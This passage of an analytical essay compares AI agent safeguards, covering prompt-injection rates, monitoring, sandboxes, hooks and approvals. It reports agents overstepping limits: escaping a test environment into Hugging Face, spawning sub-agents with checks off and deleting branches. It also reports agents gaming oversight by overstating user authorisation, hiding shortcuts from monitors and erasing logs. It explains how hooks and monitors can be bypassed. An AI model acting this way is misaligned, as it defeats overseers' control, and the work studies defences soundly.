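| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use, professional testers | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once, compared with 38 without probes. They would barely hinder someone who needs only one success to steal a credential. Anthropic reasonably considers this test highly permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's details and risks discovery with each attempt.

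Readers can easily confuse the two ways of counting. In earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded with its improved safeguards, down from 8.0% for the model alone. The chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds in a given environment could be much higher.

Fable 5.1's coding results also come from more than one model. When a classifier for dangerous cyber content blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and Anthropic traced every successful attack to it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, though this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Still, a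 safeguard against misuse sent users' requests to a model that was vulnerable to injection.

The browser result, with no successful attacks in 110 scenarios, is the most encouraging. However, the testers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted to Fable 5.1 might do better. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true success rate could be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios either, for which the equivalent limit is 2.3%.

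### Why repeated attempts do not follow a simple formula

If every attempt had the same 0.1% chance of success and no attempt affected another, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7 is 5–6%. Rounding could explain the gap, because a true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.8% after 100 attempts. But there are also reasons to expect the formula to fail.

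The published rate is an average over scenarios, and some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose that one scenario in ten has a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt and the other nine never break. The average rate for a single attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the weak one has a 63% chance of having broken (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), so the average across all ten is 6.3%. It would be 9.5% if every scenario had a 0.1% chance of breaking on each attempt. Variation between scenarios always lowers the result for a given average rate, because many attempts go to scenarios that will never break or have already broken.

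Adaptation has the opposite effect. An attacker who learns from each refusal can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success rises as the attack goes on. The published totals combine both effects, and two numbers are not enough to separate them.

Older results differ from the formula's predictions by more than rounding could explain. The Decoder reported that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark broke through Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Some cases were evidently much harder to break than average, even with many attempts.

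The formula happens to fit for Fable 5.1's fixed attacks. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, the formula gives 0.7% after ten attempts and about 1.05% after fifteen, almost exactly the published numbers. But five successes are too few to show whether the weakness is concentrated in a few scenarios.

A low success rate per attempt can be enough for an attacker with many targets. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker will succeed once on average.

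### What auto mode catches

Prompt injection tests cover attacks from outside. Anthropic measured auto mode on a different problem, which it calls overeager behaviour, where the agent takes initiative its user did not intend. In examples from Anthropic's internal incident log, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database.

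Auto mode's classifier catches about 83% of such actions before they run. According to gu-log (2026), a technical blog that summarised the tests, the figure comes from 52 real examples, so the classifier missed about nine. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls.

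Auto mode could catch more if Anthropic accepted more interruptions. The system works in two stages, and the first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. At that rate, an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a session would stop needlessly dozens of times. The second stage removes most of those false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic says it strengthened auto mode after further testing, before making it the default in August 2026, so the current miss rate may be lower than the March figure.

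The 83% figure is probably too optimistic for an adversarial model. An overeager agent doesn't try to look harmless, but an adversarial one could choose its actions to get past the classifier. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started sub-agents with permission checks turned off. These incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and in them the model was trying to finish its user's task.

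### The phishing exercise

A well-trained agent can learn to distrust the web pages, files and tools that carry planted instructions in a prompt injection benchmark. This didn't help in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because the instruction to send out cloud credentials came from the person Claude was supposed to obey, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

Training the model to follow its user more faithfully would not have fixed the problem and might have made it worse. Anthropic says that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

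The company concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft. Egress controls would have blocked the outgoing request whatever its purpose, and file system limits would have kept the agent from reading the credential. Preventing the read is safer, because an agent that has the credential could still send it to any destination the network filter permits.

Anthropic's word "only" may be slightly too strong. According to gu-log, auto mode trusts only the current code repository by default, and its block rules cover sending data out. A classifier that applied those rules could block a transfer because of its destination, even when the user appears to be acting in good faith. But it might also treat the user's prompt as permission and fail for the same reason as the other model defences. An operator would have to run the test to find out, but can know the effect of removing the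 file in advance.

### Harms that fixed rules cannot describe

An administrator can easily put a fixed limit on a credential that the agent's task doesn't require. The incidents in Anthropic's log are harder to prevent because they involved the kind of access developers often need. An administrator could forbid an agent to delete any remote branch, but developers routinely delete old branches. A better rule would have to identify which branches the user meant, and that information is in the conversation, which only a person or a model can interpret.

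Microsoft acknowledges that detecting prompt injection with deterministic rules is an open research problem. An application gives a model outside text to influence its answer, and no fixed rule can yet separate the influence the user wants from the influence an attacker wants. Microsoft argues that probabilistic defences are still useful here because they make attacks harder.

That reply is most convincing when the attacker has few attempts and fears discovery. It is weaker for mass email, where a failed attempt does the attacker almost no harm, and for an adversarial model that works on the same project every day and can wait for a good opportunity.

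Microsoft also applies fixed rules to consequences, so that fewer cases depend on judgement. Its block on images stops the leak that would follow an injection, so it doesn't need to recognise the injection itself. The company's researchers have extended the idea in FIDES, a system that uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. In Anthropic's database incident, a read-only credential would have prevented the change without any assessment of what the user meant. It would also have prevented changes that developers wanted, so someone would have had to grant wider access each time.

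This extra work helps explain why Anthropic offers auto mode. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, and presents auto mode as a middle ground between reviewing every action and having no guardrails. Elsewhere, it says the classifier should be one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Claude Code's defaults do not follow that advice. On most individual and team plans, auto mode is on and the process sandbox is off, so a developer who never changes the settings relies on a model's judgement to protect the credential in the home directory.

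## The view that imperfect safeguards are enough when combined with detection

Compared with people who insist on a boundary, OpenAI puts more weight on what its staff can do after a safeguard has missed something. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring meant to let staff intervene before an incident escalates. Probes on the model's internal activity come first, followed by a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a person. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) combines this monitoring with alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. It calls this defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one failure does not by itself cause harm.

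### How a partial control can help

Suppose someone plants text in the developer's project instructing the agent to send the cloud credential to a stranger. If the system prompt forbids opening credential files, the agent may ignore the planted text most of the time. When it does obey, the network proxy blocks the connection to the unlisted server and logs the attempt. The agent must then find another route or give up. An adversary could eventually get past both safeguards, but they make attempts rarer, slow down those that continue and alert the security staff. A bank vault door works the same way, since it only has to hold until the police arrive.

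Detection is easier than prevention in one respect, because a monitor only has to catch one suspicious step early enough, while a safeguard that blocks actions may have to catch every dangerous step, since one miss can be enough for a theft. If an agent takes twenty suspicious steps before it reaches a credential, even a mediocre monitor has twenty chances to catch it, although a monitor that misses one step may miss similar ones for the same reason.

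Monitoring also covers the possibility that a boundary fails. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led the company to its own agents. A company that trusts its isolation completely has little reason to watch for an escape, and may first learn of one from the victim.

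Detection also helps where a fixed rule would be hard to write. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong branches of a code repository, someone who notices can often restore them from a copy. Experienced Claude Code users already seem to work this way. Anthropic found that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent mid-task more often. Anthropic doubts that this will remain effective, because an agent going off course is harder to notice as its commands become more ambitious and as users run several agents at once.

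OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of this approach working. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its evaluations before deployment had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and worked on the model's alignment.

### The time condition

The argument depends on timing. Counting from the first sign that a monitor could observe, a defender needs:

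time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

The time to detect ends when an alert reaches a person or program that can act on it. The time to respond covers reading the alert, deciding what it means and stopping the agent, and ends only when the stop takes effect. The time to harm ends when the agent does irreversible damage. A speed bump can help by delaying the harm or by producing an earlier sign of it. If it only delays the harm, something else has to detect what the agent is doing.

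In the running example, the agent can read the credential and send it out with one command, so no person could react before the transfer. The defender may still have time to revoke the credential before the thief first uses it. A program that revokes it as soon as the alert fires might be fast enough, but a response that waits until someone reads the alert the next morning probably won't be. If the agent were slowly copying a very large database instead, responding the next morning might still protect most of the data.

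Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that in March OpenAI's monitor reviewed agents' sessions only after they had ended. This timing can help with later sessions but cannot stop harm in the one under review. After the July incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so up to an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone follows the plan. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. In November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed Control Room, a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

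Responding to misbehaviour can take much longer than detecting it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began.

OpenAI had weeks of warning before the Hugging Face breach and still did not prevent it. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took a compromised service offline and repaired it, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders of the response understood how the agents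 had been cooperating. The breach began on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A faster monitor would not have helped with the June alert, because the staff who received it decided to let the evaluation continue.

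Some harms leave no time to respond. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity without delaying it, from interventions that block an action, and it places the security of model weights in the blocking group. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a company cannot recall a stolen copy however quickly it notices the theft. Detection can limit what happens next, but preventing the loss requires a control that blocks the transfer. The case for imperfect safeguards is therefore strongest for harm that is reversible or builds up slowly.

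### What the missing safeguards might have done in July

OpenAI ran the July evaluations without many of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability to attack software. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimated what several of those safeguards would have achieved. The technical report adds some detail about the checks behind the estimates.

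| Safeguard | How OpenAI checked it afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production agent software and system prompt | A new evaluation of models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test from July, with lighter research prompts as the baseline | The propensity can fall more than 100-fold |
| Auto-review of proposed actions | A run of the reviewer on a set of recorded sessions from the incident | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session |
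| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | A retrospective evaluation of the system in use in August | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |
| Classifiers for dangerous cyber tasks | Evaluations of the classifiers | They would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe |

OpenAI describes the experiments behind the 100-fold reduction as preliminary and says only that the propensity "can" fall by this much. Its blog post attributes the result to the ChatGPT agent software and system prompt, while the most detailed passage of the technical report attributes it to the Codex software and system prompt, so it isn't clear which product OpenAI tested. The practical effect also depends on the starting rate. If the agent had tried to compromise infrastructure in half of all runs, a 100-fold reduction would leave one run in 200. ExploitGym has 898 tasks,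 so a single pass through it would still produce four or five attempts. That may be few enough for staff to investigate each one, which is what someone who relies on detection wants from a partial control.

The July agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks, and several questioned in their written reasoning whether their actions were authorised before going ahead. Others refused to take part. Clear instructions might well have changed the minds of many agents like these, but would not necessarily have the same effect on a model determined to ignore them.

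Auto-review would have let some dangerous actions through if used as a barrier. It looks much better as an alarm, because it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested. However, OpenAI tested it on recordings, in which the agent could not change its approach after a refusal. An agent that found a way to act without requesting elevated permissions would also never trigger the reviewer.

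The reasoning monitor's result is most relevant to the time condition. A day's warning would have been ample under OpenAI's current rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. But OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitor's recall (the share of bad behaviour it finds) for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. The August monitor may therefore have had an advantage that no monitor could have had in early July. A test on a known incident also can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms, and frequent false alarms would make staff slower to believe a real one.

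Switching on every missing safeguard would have defeated the purpose of the test, because classifiers would have blocked the dangerous cyber tasks it used to measure hacking ability. A cautious system prompt might also have lowered the scores, but a monitor that didn't intervene would have left the test unchanged. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It now requires them whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, use tools in training or evaluations.

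### How a monitor can lose its signal

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is doing. The models in the July incident did so very openly, even when they were trying to deceive an automated grader. Training can accidentally make models less likely to do this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning.

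Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement as the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

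Google studied a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. Even after the faulty training, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, and a monitor that also examined its actions might have caught some of the rest.

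The result makes it harder for a developer to learn from its alarms. Repairing the software that an agent exploited does no harm to the monitor, but penalising the model for reasoning that sets off an alarm may teach it to leave out the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Google cites the training error as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A developer that follows this rule gives up one way of correcting a model to keep a source of evidence about it.

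An agent might also interfere with the record. In the July incident, some models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the grader. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that monitoring an adversarial agent helps only if the agent cannot subvert the monitoring. He wants companies to treat the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as security-critical, and everything an agent writes as untrusted input.

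An operator can tolerate a classifier that misses some attacks if the logs are reliable, but an agent that can edit the logs or switch off the alarm may defeat the whole system of safeguards. So this approach still needs at least one real boundary, which puts the monitoring system and the means of stopping the agent outside its reach. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps that could have let agents avoid the monitoring OpenAI had in place by 21 July. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this.

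Accurate logs can also fail to reveal an attack. If planted text causes an agent to send data through a service it is allowed to use, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although this slows the agent down and does not catch everything.

### When isolation hides the agent

Adding a layer can also make another layer less effective. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their employees' computers, which monitors running programs for signs of an attack and can alert a security team immediately. When these companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why the software could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined the agent's code also blocked the security software, which could observe only a single opaque hypervisor process.

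Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is "not the same as live monitoring". The virtual machine makes some harms impossible or much slower, but without live monitoring the others take longer to detect. That tradeoff is good for the developer's credential, which was never in the virtual machine and so doesn't need to be monitored there. It may be bad for the project folder, because the agent can read and change those files and the company's usual software could not detect misuse.

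Moving the security software into the virtual machine would let it monitor activity there again, but would also put it closer to the agent. An agent that gained full administrator rights there might be able to disable the software or feed it false information. Monitoring from outside is harder to tamper with but shows less. Monitoring tool calls is a useful compromise, since Anthropic routes them through proxies that can inspect what comes back. However, a proxy sees what enters and leaves the virtual machine, and may reveal little about what a program is doing inside it.

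OpenAI faces the same problem in its research systems. After July it began requiring virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code from models. It is also installing more sensors on the host machines and collecting more security logs. Companies that want both isolation and visibility have to build in visibility deliberately, because their existing security software may stop working when they add isolation.

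### Why the risk has been low

A company might argue from its record that imperfect safeguards have been enough so far. In its August report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to be low, up from "very low" previously (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In October, METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

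METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

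If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that the same safeguards would contain a more capable model. Such a model might do harm faster and hide it better, and either would make the time condition harder to meet. Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and its report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

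Supporters of detection can answer that monitoring will improve too. When OpenAI paused its long-running model in July, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the solution to such problems was careful measurement and monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, credits OpenAI for the pause but objects that a developer who repairs one marginal problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". The disagreement is partly about which failures a developer sees. Each repair should make the next model safer if the monitor catches a representative sample of failures, but if it mostly catches clumsy ones, the developer may remove those and leave the better-hidden ones in place.

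Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can overlook serious failures even when no model is hiding them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by using an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth case, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage. This wider scan found the same four cases and no others of similar severity,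 but by then the January intrusion was at least seven months old.

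## Whether rules, hooks and approvals on single actions are boundaries

Claude Code applies permission rules, hooks and approval prompts before a tool call runs, so they avoid the kind of delay that left Anthropic's January intrusion undiscovered for months. They also work outside the agent's model, so a misbehaving agent can't simply ignore them. But each one checks a single proposed action, while the developer in the running example wants to make sure the cloud credential never reaches a stranger. Blocking one action prevents that leak only if no other action can cause it.

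### How Claude Code decides on a tool call

The Claude Code program, which runs on the laptop under the developer's own account, enforces the verdict. When the model requests a tool call, Claude Code first runs all the matching hooks in parallel. If a hook exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call before checking any permission rules. If a hook exits with code 0 and prints nothing, the call moves on to the rules. If hooks return different decisions, Claude Code applies the most restrictive one.

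Claude Code then checks the deny, ask and allow rules in that order. If none of them applies, the result depends on the session's permission mode. In manual mode a person decides about edits and most commands, and in auto mode the classifier usually does. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes a mode that refuses anything the user hasn't already allowed and another that skips the prompts. According to Anthropic, a hook's refusal holds in every mode, so developers can't avoid it by switching modes.

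A deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, and the model can't call it. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only the calls that match a pattern. Shell commands are harder to match because one line can chain several commands. Claude Code splits the line into separate commands and applies a deny rule if any command matches, but it approves the line automatically only if every command qualifies.

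### How Codex separates limits from questions

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two Codex settings that an operator can combine in several ways. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never ask | Codex can only read files |
| Read-only | Ask on request | Codex asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
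| Workspace write | Ask on request | Codex works freely in the project and asks before it edits elsewhere or uses the network |
| Workspace write | Ask on request, with Auto-review | The limits stay the same, but a model answers most of the requests |
| None | Never ask | Codex has no sandbox and needs no approval |

With this design, an operator can turn off approval prompts without giving the agent more access. Claude Code's permission rules both restrict tools and control when it asks for approval. Its mode for skipping prompts adds no operating-system limits, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines.

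The sandboxes also differ in scope. OpenAI says the Codex sandbox covers both the commands Codex starts and its built-in file operations, while Claude Code's covers only shell commands and the processes they start.

OpenAI is testing a newer system for Codex that sets file and network limits in one named profile. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that these profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If an older setting appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the profile. An operator could therefore write a strict profile and run the agent under a different policy without noticing.

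### The case for hooks

Supporters of hooks argue that a persuasive request can't change the result of a fixed check. Vaughan (2026), in *Hook Gotchas*, calls hooks the layer that makes an agent's compliance "guaranteed rather than probable". A model always has some chance of ignoring an instruction not to write secrets to files, but when a hook in Codex exits with code 2, the software blocks the call. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the instruction to send out the credentials came from Claude's own user, and Claude nearly always complied. A hook that blocked every call naming the credentials file would have done so however innocent the request looked.

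Fixed hooks are also easy to test, because an engineer can feed them sample tool calls before any agent runs and confirm that they refuse the right ones. A hook can also use details that an operating system doesn't interpret. For example, the kernel can block a connection to a code-hosting service but can't easily determine which branch the agent is trying to delete, while a hook may find the branch's name in the tool call's arguments.

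Vaughan's guarantee covers the call that the hook blocks, but OpenAI claims much less about whether blocking it prevents the outcome. OpenAI's *Hooks* calls the check before a tool call "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. It also says that hooks don't yet intercept every shell call. A Codex hook therefore isn't a boundary by the standard of what a vendor undertakes to defend.

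A check on single actions can still bound an outcome if every route to the outcome passes through the check, the check interprets each action correctly, and the agent cannot change the check. For example, an agent might have no shell and be able to contact people only through an email tool, which sends only to the address in a separate recipient field. A hook can compare that address with a list of approved ones. If an administrator keeps the hook and the list out of the agent's reach and configures the system to block the call if the hook fails, the hook is a real boundary on who can receive the agent's email. If the agent also gets a shell with open network access, the hook no longer limits where the company's data can go.

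### Every route must pass through the check

A coding agent has at least two routes to a file, the built-in file tools and the shell. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for staff and students, warns that a control on one route "does not automatically cover the other". It says the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

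| Control | What it covers | What it does not cover | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rule on a file | Built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises in the shell | Programs that open the file themselves | Claude Code |
| Hook on the file-editing tools | Calls to those tools | Files that shell commands change | Claude Code |
| Process sandbox | Shell commands and every process they start | Built-in file tools, hooks and local tool servers | The operating system |
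| Container around the whole of Claude Code | All of the above | Anything the operator mounts or permits | The operating system |

Using permission rules with the sandbox closes much of the gap. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths in the permission rules to the sandbox's configuration. If the developer has denied reads of the credential file, Claude Code then blocks its file tools from reading it, and the operating system blocks sandboxed shell commands. Hooks and local tool servers can still open the file, as can any command that someone allows to run outside the sandbox. Users may also be able to undo the restriction, because a sandbox setting that allows a read overrides one that denies it, according to the University of Vermont. Administrators can prevent this by accepting allowed paths only from centrally managed settings.

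A call can also get past a hook that should have checked it but failed. According to Anthropic, if a hook's script is missing, crashes or runs past its time limit, usually ten minutes, Claude Code by default continues the call through the normal permission process. Codex also reports an error but runs the call anyway if a hook returns certain answers that Codex doesn't yet support, such as a request to ask the user.

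When a hook breaks, Claude Code usually displays an error notice in the session's transcript, so Vaughan's claim that a broken hook fails silently is too strong in this case. But the notice does little good in an unattended session, where the agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone reads it.

### The check must interpret the action correctly

A rule or hook has to predict what a command will do from its text. For shell commands this is impossible in general, because no program can determine for every possible script whether running it will open a particular file. A check can avoid the problem by refusing everything it doesn't recognise, but it will then refuse a lot of legitimate work. An operating system can check a program's request to open the file against its policy when the program makes the request, so it doesn't have to predict which commands will lead to one.

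In its documentation, Anthropic calls rules that try to constrain a shell command's arguments "fragile" and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is worded. A filter can restrict a hook to certain commands, but Anthropic describes the filter as best-effort and recommends permission rules for hard limits. If Claude Code can't tell which commands a line contains, it runs the hook regardless of the filter.

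Checks are more reliable when a tool's arguments have a fixed meaning. When Claude asks to read a file through a built-in tool, the call contains the file's path. That path might be a link to another file, so Claude Code applies deny rules to both the requested path and the file it leads to. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. Few shell commands allow such a thorough check in advance.

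An operator can sometimes put the check closer to the point where an action takes effect. Anthropic says its cloud sessions restrict pushes to the current branch of a code repository. The developer's real GitHub token stays outside the session, behind a proxy, and the agent has only a limited credential. A push therefore has to go through the proxy to authenticate, whatever command started it. This protects better than a rule that looks for the usual wording of a push command.

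### The agent must be unable to change the check

A project's hooks and settings usually sit in a folder inside the project, where the agent works. Claude Code treats this folder as protected, but the mode that skips permission prompts also skips prompts for writing to this folder. In its default sandbox mode, Codex makes its configuration folder and everything in it read-only.

Companies can go further by managing hooks centrally, because in both products developers can't switch off a managed hook from their own settings. This protection works only if the agent can't edit the managed files, which is another reason not to run an agent with administrator rights.

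Codex also requires the user to review each unmanaged hook before it can run. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the hook's definition. If the definition changes, Codex skips the hook until the user approves it again. This protects users from running a program they haven't reviewed, but a hook awaiting review doesn't block anything, so a user who ignores the warning may work without a safeguard they believe is on.

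Hooks are also a risk themselves because they are programs that run with the user's full permissions. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code loaded a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's hook could run as soon as the user opened the project. Anthropic fixed all three by waiting to load these settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. Non-interactive sessions never show that prompt and treat the folder as trusted, so Anthropic advises developers to review an unfamiliar project's settings before starting such a session.

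Other extensions can also override a check. A Claude Code mod is a plug-in whose code runs inside the Claude Code process. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or hook has refused. With either, the refusal stands by default. An individual developer who relies on a deny rule is therefore also relying on every installed mod not to override it.

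### Hooks that ask a model

Some hooks use a model instead of fixed rules. In Claude Code, prompt hooks send the proposed call to a Claude model for a single yes-or-no decision, and agent hooks start a second agent that can read files and search the code for up to 50 turns before it decides. Both can handle questions that no fixed rule could answer, such as whether a change matches what the user asked for. But like any classifier, the reviewing model has a miss rate. The agent under review also writes the call's arguments, which the reviewing model reads, so the agent has some influence over the decision.

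Claude Code enforces a prompt hook's refusal as firmly as a fixed hook's, so the two can look equally strong in a list of safeguards. Anthropic calls hooks "deterministic control" but recommends model-based hooks, such as prompt and agent hooks, for decisions that require judgement. It describes agent hooks as experimental and prefers command hooks for production work. Codex skips prompt and agent hooks and runs only command hooks. But a command can itself call a model, so an operator has to find out what the program does before treating its result as deterministic.

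### How much a person's approval is worth

When Claude Code launched, it could read freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers who could read shell commands. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

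The 93% approval rate isn't a miss rate, because it counts approvals of harmful and harmless prompts together. If a developer sees 1,000 prompts, two of them harmful, and approves 930, the 70 refusals could include both harmful actions or neither. The decline in attention is stronger evidence of a problem, since a person who has stopped reading will approve a harmful command about as readily as a harmless one.

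Anthropic responded by adding the process sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. In the example, the developer would see 160 prompts instead of 1,000. If both harmful actions needed to leave the sandbox, they would make up one prompt in 80 instead of one in 500, and the developer would have more time to consider each one. But most commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt, so a harmful command that stayed within the project folder would no longer reach the developer. The change helps if the sandbox's limits cover the most serious harms.

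A careless approval can outlast the session in which it was given. If a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in that code repository. Approval to edit files expires when the session ends.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frequent prompts can make users less safe. Some Codex users respond by turning off the sandbox, approving commands they don't understand, or writing rules that allow too much. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, and such commands can run almost any program. An organisation that counts only its approval prompts would miss these users, because their rules have removed the prompts.

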